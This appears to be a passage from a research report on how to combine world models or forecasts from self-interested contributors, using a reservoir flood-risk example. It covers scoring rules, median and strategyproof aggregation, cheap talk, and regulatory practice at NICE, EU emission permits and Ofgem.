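In 2006 Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn, Moldovanu and Zame proved a limit on what payments based on reports can achieve. In their setting, each party has several pieces of private information, which also affect how much the others gain or lose from a decision. The rule for making that decision must make honesty best for each party whatever the others know, provided that the others are honest. Except in special cases, the only deterministic rule that does this gives the same decision whatever the parties report.

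A version of the reservoir example shows why. Suppose the company knows both q and how badly the gates wear at high water. Wear raises the town's flood risk and costs the company money. Many combinations of q and wear lie on the planner's boundary between high and medium water. At each of them the company must be indifferent between the two levels, or it would misreport to get the one it prefers. But for given reports from the others, the payment can depend only on the policy chosen, so it can offset only one fixed difference in profit, and the company's actual difference changes along the boundary. The simple reservoir avoids this problem because high water is always worth exactly £3 million more than medium water, whatever the value of q, but real contributors will rarely have such a constant difference in profit.

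The theorem doesn't cover rules that choose partly at random, or weaker standards under which honesty only has to be best on average, given what contributors believe about one another. It also assumes that payments depend only on reports made before the outcome. Claudio Mezzetti had already shown in 2004 that payments based on reports made after the outcome avoid the limit. In his scheme, the parties report their information and the planner chooses the policy with the highest total value. Everyone then reports what they gained or lost, and each party receives the total of the others' reported results, perhaps minus a fixed fee. Each party therefore wants the policy that is best for the whole group.

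At the reservoir, the company would have to pay £500 million in any year when the town flooded. Moving from medium to high water earns the company £3 million a year, but if q is 4%, it also adds £6 million to its expected payments. If q is 2.1%, it adds £3.15 million, so even understating q just enough to cross the 2% threshold loses the company money. A proper scoring rule would need a payment of billions to deter so small a lie, even as a single bet. The company's break-even point matches the planner's 2% threshold only by a coincidence of the invented figures. The planner certifies medium water for any q up to 5%, although low water has the higher total value once q exceeds 4%. If q is 4.5%, both the company and the town would gain by exaggerating it. Mezzetti's result requires a planner that maximises total value, and a fixed safety limit doesn't always do that.

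The scheme also relies on honest reports of losses. The town's report of its damage doesn't affect its own payment, so the town has no reason to lie or to tell the truth, and a small bribe or a grudge could determine what it reports. The company's payment can't simply go to the town, because a fully compensated town would stop caring about floods. A bankrupt company can't pay £500 million, so the parties would want a bond or insurance in advance. No scheme of this kind would work for a catastrophe large enough to destroy the institutions that collect payments.

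### The Gaia Network's incentives

*Gaia Network* proposes a web of models that also relies on economic incentives. The web would score contributions by how much they reduce "free energy", a statistical measure of how poorly a model accounts for its data. Users could compare contributions in this common unit and eventually set prices for knowledge. Rival models of the same thing could coexist, and users would choose whichever predicted best for them.

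When the calculations are exact, free energy is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the data. Paying people to reduce it is therefore much like using the logarithmic scoring rule, which rewards honesty if the data arrive after the forecast. The scheme seems promising for models of quantities such as crop yields or electricity demand, as long as the people who supply the models have little stake in what the users decide.

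The case for payments looks much weaker for the reservoir. The company's story about the new forest fits the old record 1.7 times as well as the true model, so giving credit for explaining past data would immediately put the false model 0.55 units ahead. On new data, the true model would gain only 0.0079 units a year on average and need about 70 years to catch up. The network could avoid this by paying only for predictions registered in advance, but the payments would still have to outweigh the company's £3 million a year.

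The proposal says little about contributors with such interests, and it leaves mechanisms against collusion to future research. Its designers built a prototype for farming and conservation projects in Colombia, but they did not fully implement or validate the free-energy economy or the models of whom to trust. The prototype combined public satellite data with the projects' own reports to produce assessments for investors, donors and buyers of environmental credits. The projects therefore stood to receive more money if the assessments were favorable.

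## Can a combining rule resist distortion without payments?

Payments only work if somebody can collect them, and fining a country for a bad forecast is hard. Laraki and Varloot (2021), in *Level-Strategyproof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty*, add that payments are impossible when the event is far in the future or a bad decision could be catastrophic. Without payments, the parties have to rely on the combining rule, the formula that turns several contributions into one.

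### Means and medians

Suppose the planner needs a single figure for q. The river agency reports 4% in every case, while the power company and the town try different reports.

| Company | Agency | Town | Mean | Policy with mean | Median | Policy with median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 10% | 5.3% | Low | 4% | Medium |
| 0% | 4% | 10% | 4.7% | Medium | 4% | Medium |
| 0% | 4% | 12% | 5.3% | Low | 4% | Medium |
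| 0% | 4% | 60% | 21.3% | None | 4% | Medium |

If the rule takes the mean of the reports, the company can change the policy from low water to medium by reporting 0%. The town can change it back by reporting 12%, or keep the AI system off by reporting 60%. The town has the advantage because no report can be below zero. Averaging the logarithms of the reports would give the advantage to the company, which could get high water certified by reporting 0.2% against the town's 10%.

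The median stays at 4% in every row. The company can only move it by reporting more than 4%, which would raise it. This illustrates a general result for contributors with single-peaked preferences, who each have a favourite value and, of any two values on the same side of it, prefer the nearer one. If a contributor's favourite is below the median, an honest report is already below the median too, so lowering it changes nothing, and raising it past the median can only move the result further from the favourite. The reverse applies to a favourite above the median. The median is therefore strategyproof, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report.

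Hervé Moulin worked out in 1980 which other rules have this property. As *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) explains, if a strategyproof rule treats all n contributors alike and never picks a value when everyone would prefer another, it must be the median of their reports and n − 1 fixed numbers, which Moulin called phantom voters. With three contributors and phantoms at 0% and 100%, the rule is the ordinary median. If both phantoms are at 6%, reports of 2%, 4% and 10% give 6%, and the planner certifies low water. If both are at 100%, the rule always picks the highest report.

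These rules also resist collusion, because the company and the farmers can't both gain by coordinating false reports. But the rules don't stop anyone from adding reports. If the company submits 2% again through two consultancies, the five reports are 2%, 2%, 2%, 4% and 10%, and the median falls from 4% to 2%. The parties have to decide who may submit a report before the rule can protect them.

### What the median leaves out

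In Moulin's theorem, an honest report is the value that a contributor wants the planner to use, which may differ from the value the contributor believes. The company wants the planner to use 2% whether the true q is 2%, 4% or 10%, so it reports 2% in every case. Contributors can't gain by misreporting the value they want, but their reports may contain no information about the river.

The rule that picks the highest report shows how little strategyproofness guarantees. For a single parameter, it gives the same answer as the worst-case rule. If the town wants 10%, it reports 10% and gets it. The town has no need to exaggerate because it already controls the outcome.

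The median has the opposite weakness. If the town is right and q is 10%, the planner still uses 4% and certifies medium water, which floods the town in 2% of years, twice the limit. A safety certificate is supposed to cover this possibility, but the median is the same whether the highest report is 5% or 50%, so it discards the evidence of the one contributor who knows about a danger.

A rule that picks a value between the reports, such as the mean or the median, can miss a danger even when everybody reports honestly and nobody is an outlier. Piccione and Rubinstein, in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, show that people often fail to see that two weak signs of a rare event add up to strong evidence. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the river is severe, and two hydrologists each find independent evidence that multiplies the odds by six. Each now puts the chance at 24%, so the mean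 and the median are also 24%. Combining the evidence by Bayes' rule gives about 65%. No rule of this kind can reach that answer from the two reports, so the hydrologists should share their evidence as well as their conclusions.

Laraki and Varloot extend Moulin's approach from single numbers to whole probability distributions, such as a curve that gives the chance of exceeding each flood size. One of their rules takes the median of the contributors' figures at every flood size. No contributor can submit a false curve to move the merged chance closer to the value they want, whichever flood size the planner later chooses as a threshold.

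Their other main rule keeps more of the disagreement. If three experts are each certain of a different flood size, it gives each size a probability of one third, whereas the median puts all the probability on the middle one. For three contributors, the merged chance at each threshold is the median of their figures and the numbers 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. This works less well as a compromise when the event is rare. Whenever all three reports are below a third, the result is the highest of them, so reports of 2%, 4% and 10% give 10%. The rule was designed to represent everyone in proportion, but it gives the most worried contributor full control over rare events. The median of the same reports would be 4% however high that contributor's figure was.

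Real preferences may not be single-peaked either. If the gates keep their present routine when no policy passes, the company prefers a veto to low water. Suppose the agency reports 10% and the town 25%. The company can raise the median from 10% to 25% by reporting 25% instead of 2%. This gets it the veto, so it gains by misreporting even when the rule takes the median.

### Many parameters at once

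A world model has many parameters, and contributors often supply data rather than final values. *Incentive compatible regression learning* (Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia, 2010) gives the example of the fashion chain Zara, which used regression to predict each shop's demand from past sales and the manager's requests for stock. Managers' pay depended heavily on their own shops' sales, and researchers who worked on the system believed that managers often requested more stock than they needed.

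Regression fits a line or curve to data, usually by minimising the sum of squared errors. When there is only one value to estimate, this gives the mean, while minimising the sum of absolute errors gives the median. Dekel and colleagues prove that regression with absolute errors keeps the median's resistance to distortion. If each contributor supplies one data point and only cares how close the fitted curve comes to it, this method, unlike regression with squared errors, is strategyproof, even against groups.

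For instance, the operators of ten dams could each report the size of a large flood on their river. The parties would fit a line relating flood size to the area that drains into each river, and use it to set the rules for every dam. An operator whose figure is above the line couldn't pull the line up by reporting a higher figure.

Chen, Podimata and colleagues (2018), in *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions*, found more rules of this kind, for any number of explanatory variables. One type suits a cautious regulator who wants most of the floods to lie below the line. If there were only a single value to estimate, the regulator could use the report at any chosen rank, such as the second-highest. Quantile regression, the standard extension of this idea to explanatory variables, is not strategyproof. Instead, the regulator can split the ten dams into the five with the smallest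 drainage areas and the five with the largest, then draw the line that passes through the second-highest point in each group. Chen and colleagues prove that this rule is strategyproof, as long as the areas are public and nobody can misreport them.

Such rules are easy to get wrong. Chen and colleagues found a mistake in an earlier proof for a family of line-fitting rules. In their counterexample, a contributor whose true value is 3 gets a fitted value of 1 by reporting truthfully, but 1.8 by reporting 1.8.

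Resisting distortion also reduces accuracy. Chen and colleagues show that in the worst case, any strategyproof rule has at least twice the squared error of ordinary regression. The results are weaker when contributors care about many points instead of one. For some simple types of curve, Dekel and colleagues give a rule without payments whose total error is at most three times the lowest possible, and prove that no such rule can do better.

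The power company fits neither assumption, because it cares about the policy and not about any particular data point. Merging the parameters one at a time doesn't solve this. Suppose three contributors submit these figures.

| Contributor | q | Flood chance at high water | Risk at high water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 4% | 0.5 | 2.0% |
| Town | 8% | 0.25 | 2.0% |
| Company | 2% | 0.2 | 0.4% |
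| Medians of the parameters | 4% | 0.25 | 1.0% |

Two of the three contributors think high water is twice as risky as the limit allows, yet the merged model certifies it. The agency can prevent this by reporting a q of 5%. The risk at high water then rises to 1.25%, and medium water, which has a flood chance of 0.2, barely passes. So taking medians one parameter at a time can give even a conscientious contributor a reason to misreport.

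The planner could instead take the median of the contributors' final risk estimates, which would be 2% here, and reject high water. Or it could take the median of their preferred water levels, which would be strategyproof if everyone's preferences over the levels were single-peaked. But the parties would then be voting on the policy, and the world model would no longer have a role.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite limit

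All these rules depend on limits on what contributors can want. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s that if contributors may rank the outcomes in any order, the only deterministic strategyproof rules are dictatorships, where one fixed contributor always gets their favourite outcome, and rules that have only two possible outcomes. The parties could hold a majority vote between medium water and the present routine without giving anyone a reason to lie, but whoever chose those two options would have a great deal of power.

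*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) applied the theorem to AI systems that learn what several people want by watching them act, then try to do what is best for the group. The theorem applies if people care much more about the AI's later behaviour than about their own demonstrations, and every non-trivial rule then gives somebody a reason to give a misleading demonstration. In a small simulated grid world, one person did best by acting honestly when the other had similar preferences, but by misrepresenting their own preferences when the other's were quite different.

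Fickinger and colleagues also found a way to reduce lying without payments, which is to let people really receive whatever they choose while the AI is watching. Suppose somebody's favourite option is worth 0.5 per round and their next favourite 0.4. If the AI watches for more than 50 rounds and then acts once, they can't benefit from choosing their favourite less than 90% of the time. Similarly, the parties could require the company to use its submitted inflow model when it designs flood defences for its own power station. A company that understated q would then put its own equipment at risk, though this would deter it only if the equipment were worth enough.

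More recent research applies the same limit to training by human feedback, where people compare an AI's answers and developers train it to give the preferred ones. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that under an existing method, one strategic person can make the trained policy almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about something nobody cares about. A fully strategyproof method removes the incentive to exaggerate, but with k people, its worst-case result is at most 1/k as good for the group as the best policy, or at most a tenth as good with ten people.

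One compromise is to estimate each person's preferences with a margin of error, take medians of the estimates, and choose the policy that does best in the worst case within the resulting range. People have less to gain from lying as each of them supplies more data. But the proof works only if the AI can adjust every relevant feature of the outcome independently. It can't do this at the reservoir, where keeping more water for electricity leaves less space for floodwater.

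In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study random dictatorship, which picks one person by lottery and does what that person wants. It is strategyproof because a person's report only matters if they win, and then they want it to be accurate. Its worst-case loss has no limit, since a majority with a weak preference can impose great harm on a few people. The loss was modest in four sets of real choices, on subjects such as kidney allocation and food donations. In the reservoir case, if the company, the agency and the town drew lots and q were 4%, there would be a one-in-three chance of high water and a 2% annual flood risk, although the average risk of 1% a year sounds acceptable.

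*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach to the median and gives minorities a limited power to block options. A group can block an option if all its members disapprove of it and the share of options that they all like better is large enough. The smaller the group, the larger that share has to be. With five possible water levels, one contributor out of four could block the level they liked least, but not the one they liked second least. This would protect the town from high water without letting it block everything. Like the median, this rule works only if the parties control who counts as a contributor.

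### Advice from biased experts

The planner could also treat contributions as advice instead of feeding them into a fixed formula. Economists call messages cheap talk when sending them does not directly affect the sender's payoff and nobody can verify them. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that when cheap talk comes from a single expert with a known bias, the expert can only tell the decision maker which of several ranges the truth lies in.

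Suppose that every q from 0% to 10% is equally likely, and the company would like the planner to use a figure one percentage point below the truth. If the planner took exact reports at face value, the company would subtract a point, and if the planner then added the point back, the company would subtract two. But the company can credibly say whether q is above or below 7%. The planner then uses the middle of that range, 3.5% or 8.5%. When q is exactly 7%, the company would like the planner to use 6%, which is equally far from 3.5% and 8.5%, so the company has no reason to lie about which side of 7% q is on.

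A smaller bias allows more detail. Lecture notes from Columbia University show that when both sides' losses grow with the square of the error, each range is narrower than the one below it by four times the bias. With a bias of 0.3 points, the company can distinguish four ranges, with widths of 4.3, 3.1, 1.9 and 0.7 points. With a bias of 2.5 points or more, it can't communicate anything. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the original proof and confirms that the theorem holds.

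The company in the main example is an even worse adviser, because it prefers high water whatever q is. It would always send the message that led to the highest water level, so the planner would learn nothing from it. If the company were liable for some of the flood damage, its preferred level would depend on q and its advice would become useful.

A planner can learn much more from two biased experts than from one if the experts disagree with the planner about different things. Battaglini (1999), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proved that the planner can then learn the whole truth, however strong the biases are. Suppose the planner must decide how much space to leave empty in the reservoir in winter and how much water to release in summer. The company is biased only about winter, when it wants too little empty space, and the farmers are biased only about summer, when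 they want too much water released. If both know the river perfectly, the planner can ask the farmers about winter and the company about summer, and neither has a reason to lie.

The method also works when each expert has some bias on both questions. Suppose the company would like 2 million cubic metres less empty space in winter than the planner would, and 1 million more released in summer. The planner can let the company's answer move the plan only along a line where each extra million of winter space comes with 2 million more of summer water. If a lie moves the plan by t million of winter space, the plan's squared distance from the company's ideal rises from 5 to 5 + 5t², so any lie makes the company worse off. The planner uses the farmers' answer in the same way, along a different line. Together, the two answers determine the whole plan unless the experts' biases point in the same or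 exactly opposite directions.

The company and the town fail this condition. They may argue about q, the gates and the weather forecasts, but each of these matters to them only because it affects the water level, and their preferences about the level are exactly opposed. Adding parameters doesn't help if they all matter only through their effect on the water level.

Battaglini also assumes that both experts see the exact truth, that the planner knows their biases, and that there is no limit on the possible answers. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, show why the last assumption matters. The reservoir holds only 100 million cubic metres. If the farmers' answer implies 60 million of empty space and the company's implies 50 million of stored water, the planner knows that somebody lied, but not who. To keep both honest, the planner needs a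 response that neither would like. Ambrus and Takahashi prove that when the biases are large and point in sufficiently different directions, no such response exists for some pairs of answers, so the planner can't always learn the truth.

With many experts, the planner can use its own decisions as rewards. *Aggregation of expert opinions* (Gerardi, McLean and Postlewaite, 2009) shows that a decision maker can obtain honest information by distorting its decisions, and that the distortion can be small if there are many experts or their information is accurate.

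A simple example shows why having many reporters helps. Suppose 100 hydrologists study the river independently, and some would prefer one certified water level to another. Occasionally the planner picks one hydrologist at random and chooses between the two levels according to whether that person's report matched the others. If a lie has a one-in-a-million chance of changing the normal decision but makes a match 20 percentage points less likely, the planner has to do this in only 0.05% of decisions to deter the lie. With fewer hydrologists, each report is much more likely to change the normal decision, so the planner would have to distort decisions more often. The planner can still choose only policies that meet the safety limit, for example by sometimes choosing low water instead of medium, so the distortion would lose some electricity but not cause a flood.

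This approach needs a planner that keeps its promise to choose a worse policy, and experts with independent information. A hundred hydrologists who all rely on the company's gauges would agree even if the gauges were wrong.

### Choosing a rule

| Situation | Suitable rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Many contributors with honest errors, one parameter | Mean | One extreme report can move it |
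| Many contributors with opposed interests, one parameter | Median, or a higher rank for more caution | Reports show what people want, not what they know |
| Many contributors who each care about their own site | Regression with absolute errors | Fails if they care about the overall policy |
| Two well-informed experts with different biases, several parameters | Ask each about the questions where it has no bias | Needs known biases and nearly perfect knowledge |
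| Many independent experts, any number of parameters | Slightly distorted decisions | Needs a planner that can commit itself |
| Two directly opposed contributors | No rule is enough by itself | Needs a source that neither side controls |

The mean is worth using when the parties have good reason to trust one another, because a median needs about 57% more contributors to match the mean's precision if honest errors are normally distributed. When their interests are aligned, the parties can do better still by pooling their evidence.

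The reservoir belongs in the last row. The median of the company's 2%, the agency's 4% and the town's 10% is the agency's figure, and would be for any agency report between 2% and 10%. The rule stops the company and the town from pulling the result to either extreme, but it makes the accuracy of the merged model depend entirely on the agency. If the company can influence who runs the agency, or which gauge readings the agency sees, it can distort the model without misreporting anything itself.

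## How have regulators and negotiators handled models supplied by interested parties?

The parties at the reservoir need somebody who can check the power company's figures and overrule them if they are wrong. Several public bodies have had the same need for decades. In England, drug companies write the models used to help decide whether the National Health Service (NHS) pays for their drugs. European governments used to forecast the emissions that determined how many permits their own industries received. British energy networks forecast costs their customers will have to pay. In the European acid rain negotiations, governments supplied data to a model that calculated how much each should cut its emissions.

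| Setting | Who writes the model | Who checks it | Who decides when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs in England | Drug company | Independent academic group | A committee at NICE, the appraisal body |
| EU emission permits, 2008–2012 | Each government | European Commission | Disputed in court for five years |
| British energy networks | Each company forecasts its own costs | The regulator, Ofgem, with its own estimate | Ofgem, subject to appeal |
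| Acid rain in Europe | A research institute, using national data | The institute, together with governments | Governments, by negotiation |

### Drug appraisal in England

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) judges a new drug mainly by the cost of gaining one quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is a year of life in full health. If a drug costs £20,000 more per patient than the existing treatment and adds half a QALY, it costs £40,000 per QALY. Committees choose an acceptable cost within a range, which NICE raised from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000 in spring 2026, according to *How have NICE committees applied the new cost effectiveness thresholds*.

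A small change to a model can alter this ratio a lot, because the ratio depends on the difference between two treatments. Suppose patients get 5 QALYs from the new drug and 4.5 from the old one. If the company's model understates the old drug's figure by about 4%, putting it at 4.3, the gain rises from 0.5 to 0.7. The cost per QALY then falls from £40,000 to about £28,600, which is within the acceptable range.

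NICE lets the company write the model but requires extensive access to it. Under NICE's current manual, *Developing the guidance*, the company submits a working version with all programming code. The company's medical director signs a statement that it has disclosed all relevant clinical trial data, and the company must let drug regulators send NICE their copies. An external assessment group then criticises the model and can amend it, and a committee considers the work of both the company and the group. The company may keep some prices and unpublished results confidential, but not its methods or any assumptions that rest on clinical opinion.

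Other stakeholders who sign a confidentiality agreement can ask for the working model. They may run it only to test its reliability, so a patients' group could find a mistake in the model but couldn't use it to build a rival version. Stakeholders have to delete the model when NICE publishes its final guidance.

The external group has full access to the code, but the code doesn't show how many other models the company tried first.

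### What the reviewers change

*The type and impact of Evidence Review Group (ERG) exploratory analyses* (Carroll, Kaltenthaler and Hill-McManus, 2017) studied 100 appraisals from 2009 to 2014. The external review groups recalculated the cost per QALY in 93 of them, about eight or nine times each on average. They corrected outright errors in 35% of their reports, corrected breaches of NICE's rules or good practice in 18%, and changed assumptions that were matters of judgement in 89%.

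These judgements can change an estimate far more than the errors do. In the appraisal of the cancer drug pemetrexed, the company put the cost at £33,732 per QALY. The external group found an arithmetical mistake, but correcting it added only £85. All the group's changes together raised the cost to £47,239.

At first, the committees preferred the external groups' estimates more often than the companies'. In the 81 appraisals where NICE issued draft guidance, the committee preferred the group's estimate in 36% of drafts and the company's in 11%, and could not identify a preferred estimate in another 38%. In the final guidance, the shares were nearly equal, at 27% for the groups and 23% for the companies.

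One reason is that companies respond to an unfavourable draft with more analysis. For example, the maker of rivaroxaban, a drug that prevents strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat, estimated its cost at £18,883 per QALY compared with the older drug warfarin. The external group ran 21 analyses and got figures of up to £62,568, which the committee at first accepted as possible. After the company did more work, the committee settled on a range from £2,870 to £29,500 and accepted the drug.

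Companies can also cut the price. In 23 appraisals the company offered a special pricing scheme after the draft, and the recommendation improved in 15 of these. If the drug is cheap enough, it passes under both the company's assumptions and the external group's, so nobody has to decide which are right. Overall, only 14 of the 81 drafts recommended the drug, but 72 of the 100 final decisions did.

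The power company can't use a discount to settle an argument about q, because a discount wouldn't change the river, but it could offer to pay for flood walls. If the walls halved the chance of a flood at medium water, the yearly risk would be 1% even if q were 10%, as the town claims. The planner could then certify medium water without anyone deciding whether the town was right.

Committees may have become more sceptical of companies since Carroll and colleagues' study. *Reviewing implementation in practice of the NICE Health Technology Evaluation Manual* (2025), a survey of drug companies by their British trade association, the ABPI, covers 78 appraisals in which the committee's figure was clear. That figure was closer to the external group's estimate than to the company's in 59% of them, and the share rose from 55% in 2023–24 to 70% in 2024–25. The ABPI suspects that committees are becoming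 too averse to risk. But the same trend would appear if companies' models were becoming more optimistic, and the survey doesn't assess whose estimates were right. A company that expects the committee to raise its estimate also has a reason to submit a lower one.

### How far apart the two sides are

Before NICE adopted its current process, the manufacturer and an academic group each modelled the same drug, so their results could be compared directly. A 2005 study by Alec Miners and others found that manufacturers' estimates of the cost per QALY were significantly lower than the academic groups' estimates. Chauhan, Miners and Fischer (2007), in *Exploration of the difference in results of economic submissions*, then looked for the source of the gap in 32 appraisals.

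Manufacturers gave a higher figure than the academics for the new treatment's extra cost in only 8 of the 32 appraisals, but a higher figure for its extra benefit in 21 of the 29 that measured benefits. The two sides differed about what the new treatment cost and how well the existing treatment worked, but not significantly about how well the new treatment worked. Manufacturers tended to rate the existing treatment's effectiveness lower. An auditor at the reservoir might similarly learn more from the company's figures for the alternatives to high water than from its figures for high water.

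Chauhan and colleagues hoped to trace the gap to particular parameters but gave up because the paired models had such different structures. External groups now usually edit the company's own model, which lets everyone see how much each assumption matters. However, the company chooses the model's structure, and an assumption that the structure leaves out is harder to notice.

The size of the gap may also depend on which agency reviews the model. *Appraisals by Health Technology Assessment Agencies of Economic Evaluations* (2022) compares 36 submissions for cancer drugs in Canada with matching submissions in Britain and Australia. Although the drugs and clinical evidence were much the same, the three countries' agencies made different criticisms of the companies' models and did different amounts of reanalysis.

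The largest study, *Industry sponsorship bias in cost effectiveness analysis* (Xie and Zhou, 2022), covers published research rather than submissions to NICE. It analysed 8,192 studies from a large registry, about 30% of them sponsored by companies. Among studies in which the new treatment worked better and cost more, the sponsored ones reported a cost per QALY 33% lower than the others (95% confidence interval 26% to 40%), after adjustment for disease and study design.

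The gap was significant only in studies that relied on models, not in those that used patients' data from a single clinical trial. This fits Xie and Zhou's explanation that modellers have more freedom to choose convenient inputs. If the gap arose only because companies sponsor studies of their better-value products, a similar gap should appear in both kinds of study. However, there were fewer trial-based studies, so a gap among them would have been harder to detect. Xie and Zhou also couldn't check whether each study compared the new treatment with a suitable alternative.

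General quality scores don't seem to reveal the problem. The registry scores each study from 0 to 7 for its methods and reporting. Sponsored studies were more likely than others to score above 5, and the gap was significant among studies that scored above 3. Likewise, a power company with a good modelling team could submit the best-documented inflow submodel of any party and still have chosen its inputs for their effect on the policy.

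### Emission permits and the authority to replace a forecast

In the European Union's carbon market, power stations and factories need an allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. For 2008 to 2012, each government set the total number of allowances for its industries in a national allocation plan, based partly on its own forecast of their emissions. A high forecast brought a country's companies more allowances, most of them free, while everyone bore the harm from a weaker limit.

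The European Commission had to review the plans and had reason to be wary. In a trial period from 2005 to 2007, governments had handed out more allowances than companies turned out to need, and their price fell almost to zero. Some of the surplus may have come from honest forecasting errors or from companies that found cheap ways to cut emissions.

For the second period, the Commission applied one method to every country. It took each country's independently verified emissions for 2005 and used a common set of forecasts to adjust them for economic growth and for the fall in emissions per unit of output. For example, if a country had emitted 100 million tonnes, and the forecasts were for 30% economic growth and a 25% fall in emissions per unit of output, the method would give 97.5 million tonnes. With a government forecast of 45% growth instead, the result would be almost 109 million.

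The cuts were severe for some countries, at 26.7% for Poland and 47.8% for Estonia (Torello, 2009, *EU Court Overturns Some Emission Caps*). Both countries sued, and on 23 September 2009 the Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, annulled the Commission's decisions.

The judgment in *Republic of Poland v Commission of the European Communities* (2009) depended on who had authority over the forecast. According to a summary by the legal database InforMEA, the court held that each member state decides the total for its own plan. The Commission could reject a plan that failed the criteria in the law, but it couldn't set aside Poland's data, substitute the results of its own method and impose a ceiling. Landmark Chambers' *European Court of First Instance gives rulings on EU emissions trading* gives the Commission's failure to provide adequate reasons as a second ground. The Commission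 had to explain what was wrong with Poland's analysis, and could not do so just by preferring a different method.

The Commission appealed. KSB's *Scheme for greenhouse gas emission allowance trading* (2009) reports the Commission's argument that the court had read its powers too narrowly and had given too little weight to reducing emissions and treating all member states equally. The equal-treatment argument is strong, because governments that can each pick a forecasting method will tend to pick convenient ones, and those that don't will lose out. But on 29 March 2012 the Court of Justice dismissed both appeals. In its view, a power to judge every plan by one uniform method would have given the Commission a central role in writing the plans, a role the law had not given it.

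Poland and Estonia won without having to show that their forecasts were accurate. The Commission still got much of what it wanted by using its power to reject plans. European Sources Online records that it rejected both plans again on 11 December 2009, mainly because the totals were too high. Poland then submitted a plan that followed the method used for the other member states, according to EUbusiness. The appeals ended with only nine months left in the five-year period. From 2013, the EU avoided the problem by replacing the national totals with a single limit for the whole market.

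The reservoir's parties would need to agree in advance whether the river agency can only reject the company's 2% or can also replace it with 4%. If the agency can only reject it, the company can keep submitting new arguments for 2% while the operators' present routine continues. The company would profit from the delay, because in the earlier example that routine earned it £1 million a year more than medium water. If the agency can replace the figure, it becomes in effect the author of the inflow submodel, and the others have to trust its competence and independence.

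### A menu of contracts for energy networks

The companies that own Britain's gas pipes and power lines are local monopolies, so the regulator, Ofgem, limits what they can charge. Ofgem has to estimate their future costs, but the companies know much more about those costs than it does. A company that persuades Ofgem to expect high costs can charge more and keep part of whatever it doesn't spend.

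Ofgem's response was the Information Quality Incentive, a menu of contracts in which a company's own forecast determines its terms. Each forecast comes with an allowance, a fixed payment or charge, and a share of any difference between the allowance and the actual cost. The company keeps that share of an underspend and bears the same share of an overspend, so its total reward is

fixed payment + share × (allowance − actual cost).

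Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018) includes the menu for transmission networks. Suppose Ofgem expects the work to cost £100 million but the company knows it will cost £110 million. The menu then gives these results, in millions of pounds.

| Company's forecast | Share | Allowance | Fixed payment | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 100.0 | 2.50 | −2.50 |
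| 110 | 47.5% | 102.5 | 1.19 | −2.38 |
| 120 | 45% | 105.0 | −0.25 | −2.50 |
| 130 | 42.5% | 107.5 | −1.81 | −2.88 |
| 140 | 40% | 110.0 | −3.50 | −3.50 |

If the company honestly forecasts 110, it overspends its allowance by £7.5 million and bears 47.5% of that, or £3.56 million. The fixed payment of £1.19 million reduces its loss to about £2.38 million, the smallest loss on the menu. A company with a true cost of £130 million would similarly do best to forecast 130. Higher forecasts bring larger allowances, but the fixed payment falls by enough to make exaggeration unprofitable.

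The menu works like the quadratic scoring rule, because the penalty for a false forecast grows with the square of the error. It also has a great advantage over paying for an accurate q, because every company's actual costs become known within a few years.

But the penalty for forecasting £120 million instead of £110 million is only £125,000, assuming that the forecast doesn't affect Ofgem's own estimate. The company gains about 50p for every pound that its exaggeration adds to that estimate, so exaggerating by £10 million is profitable if it raises the estimate by more than about £250,000, or 0.25%. Ofgem can hardly avoid such influence, because much of what it knows about a network comes from the company that runs it.

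### Why Ofgem replaced the menu

More than halfway through the price controls that used the menu, Ofgem found that companies had systematically forecast higher costs than they now expected, by over 20% for some groups of companies. Ofgem acknowledged that part of this gap could reflect real savings, which the menu was also meant to encourage by letting companies keep nearly half of any underspend. A regulator therefore can't tell from a low final cost whether a company exaggerated its forecast or ran its network well.

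Ofgem also noted that the incentive to forecast accurately was weak. Under the menu for gas distribution, a company that forecast £105 million and spent £85 million earned only £0.3 million less than if it had forecast £85 million. Ofgem considered a harsher menu that would have raised this penalty to £2 million. But it asked companies whether small differences between their forecasts and its own could bring severe penalties under that menu, which would hurt a company that honestly disagreed with Ofgem and couldn't cut its costs.

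Another complaint was that the scheme was too complex. The allowance gave a 75% weight to Ofgem's estimate and 25% to the company's, which made higher forecasts seem profitable even though the fixed payments exactly cancelled this effect. Ofgem showed that it could drop the weighting and adjust the payments without changing any total reward. An incentive for honest forecasts probably does little if the people who prepare them don't understand it.

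The water regulator, Ofwat, tried an alternative that gave companies better terms for lower forecasts. In Ofwat's example, a company whose costs turn out 10% above the regulator's estimate loses 6% of that estimate if it forecast that overrun. It loses only 5% if it forecast costs equal to the estimate or 20% below it. A company that expects high costs therefore does better by forecasting lower ones. That may suit a regulator who wants low bills, but in a world model it would replace one distortion with another.

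Ofgem instead moved towards relying less on forecasts it couldn't check. Under one of its 2018 proposals, a company's share of any saving would depend on how much of its spending Ofgem could estimate independently, for example from past costs or from other companies. If Ofgem could estimate £600 million out of £1 billion this way, and allowed a 50% share on that part and nothing on the rest, the company's overall share would be 30%. Oxera (2020), a consultancy, reports that for the next electricity distribution controls, Ofgem proposed basing the share on its confidence in the cost estimates, and separately rewarding good and ambitious business plans.

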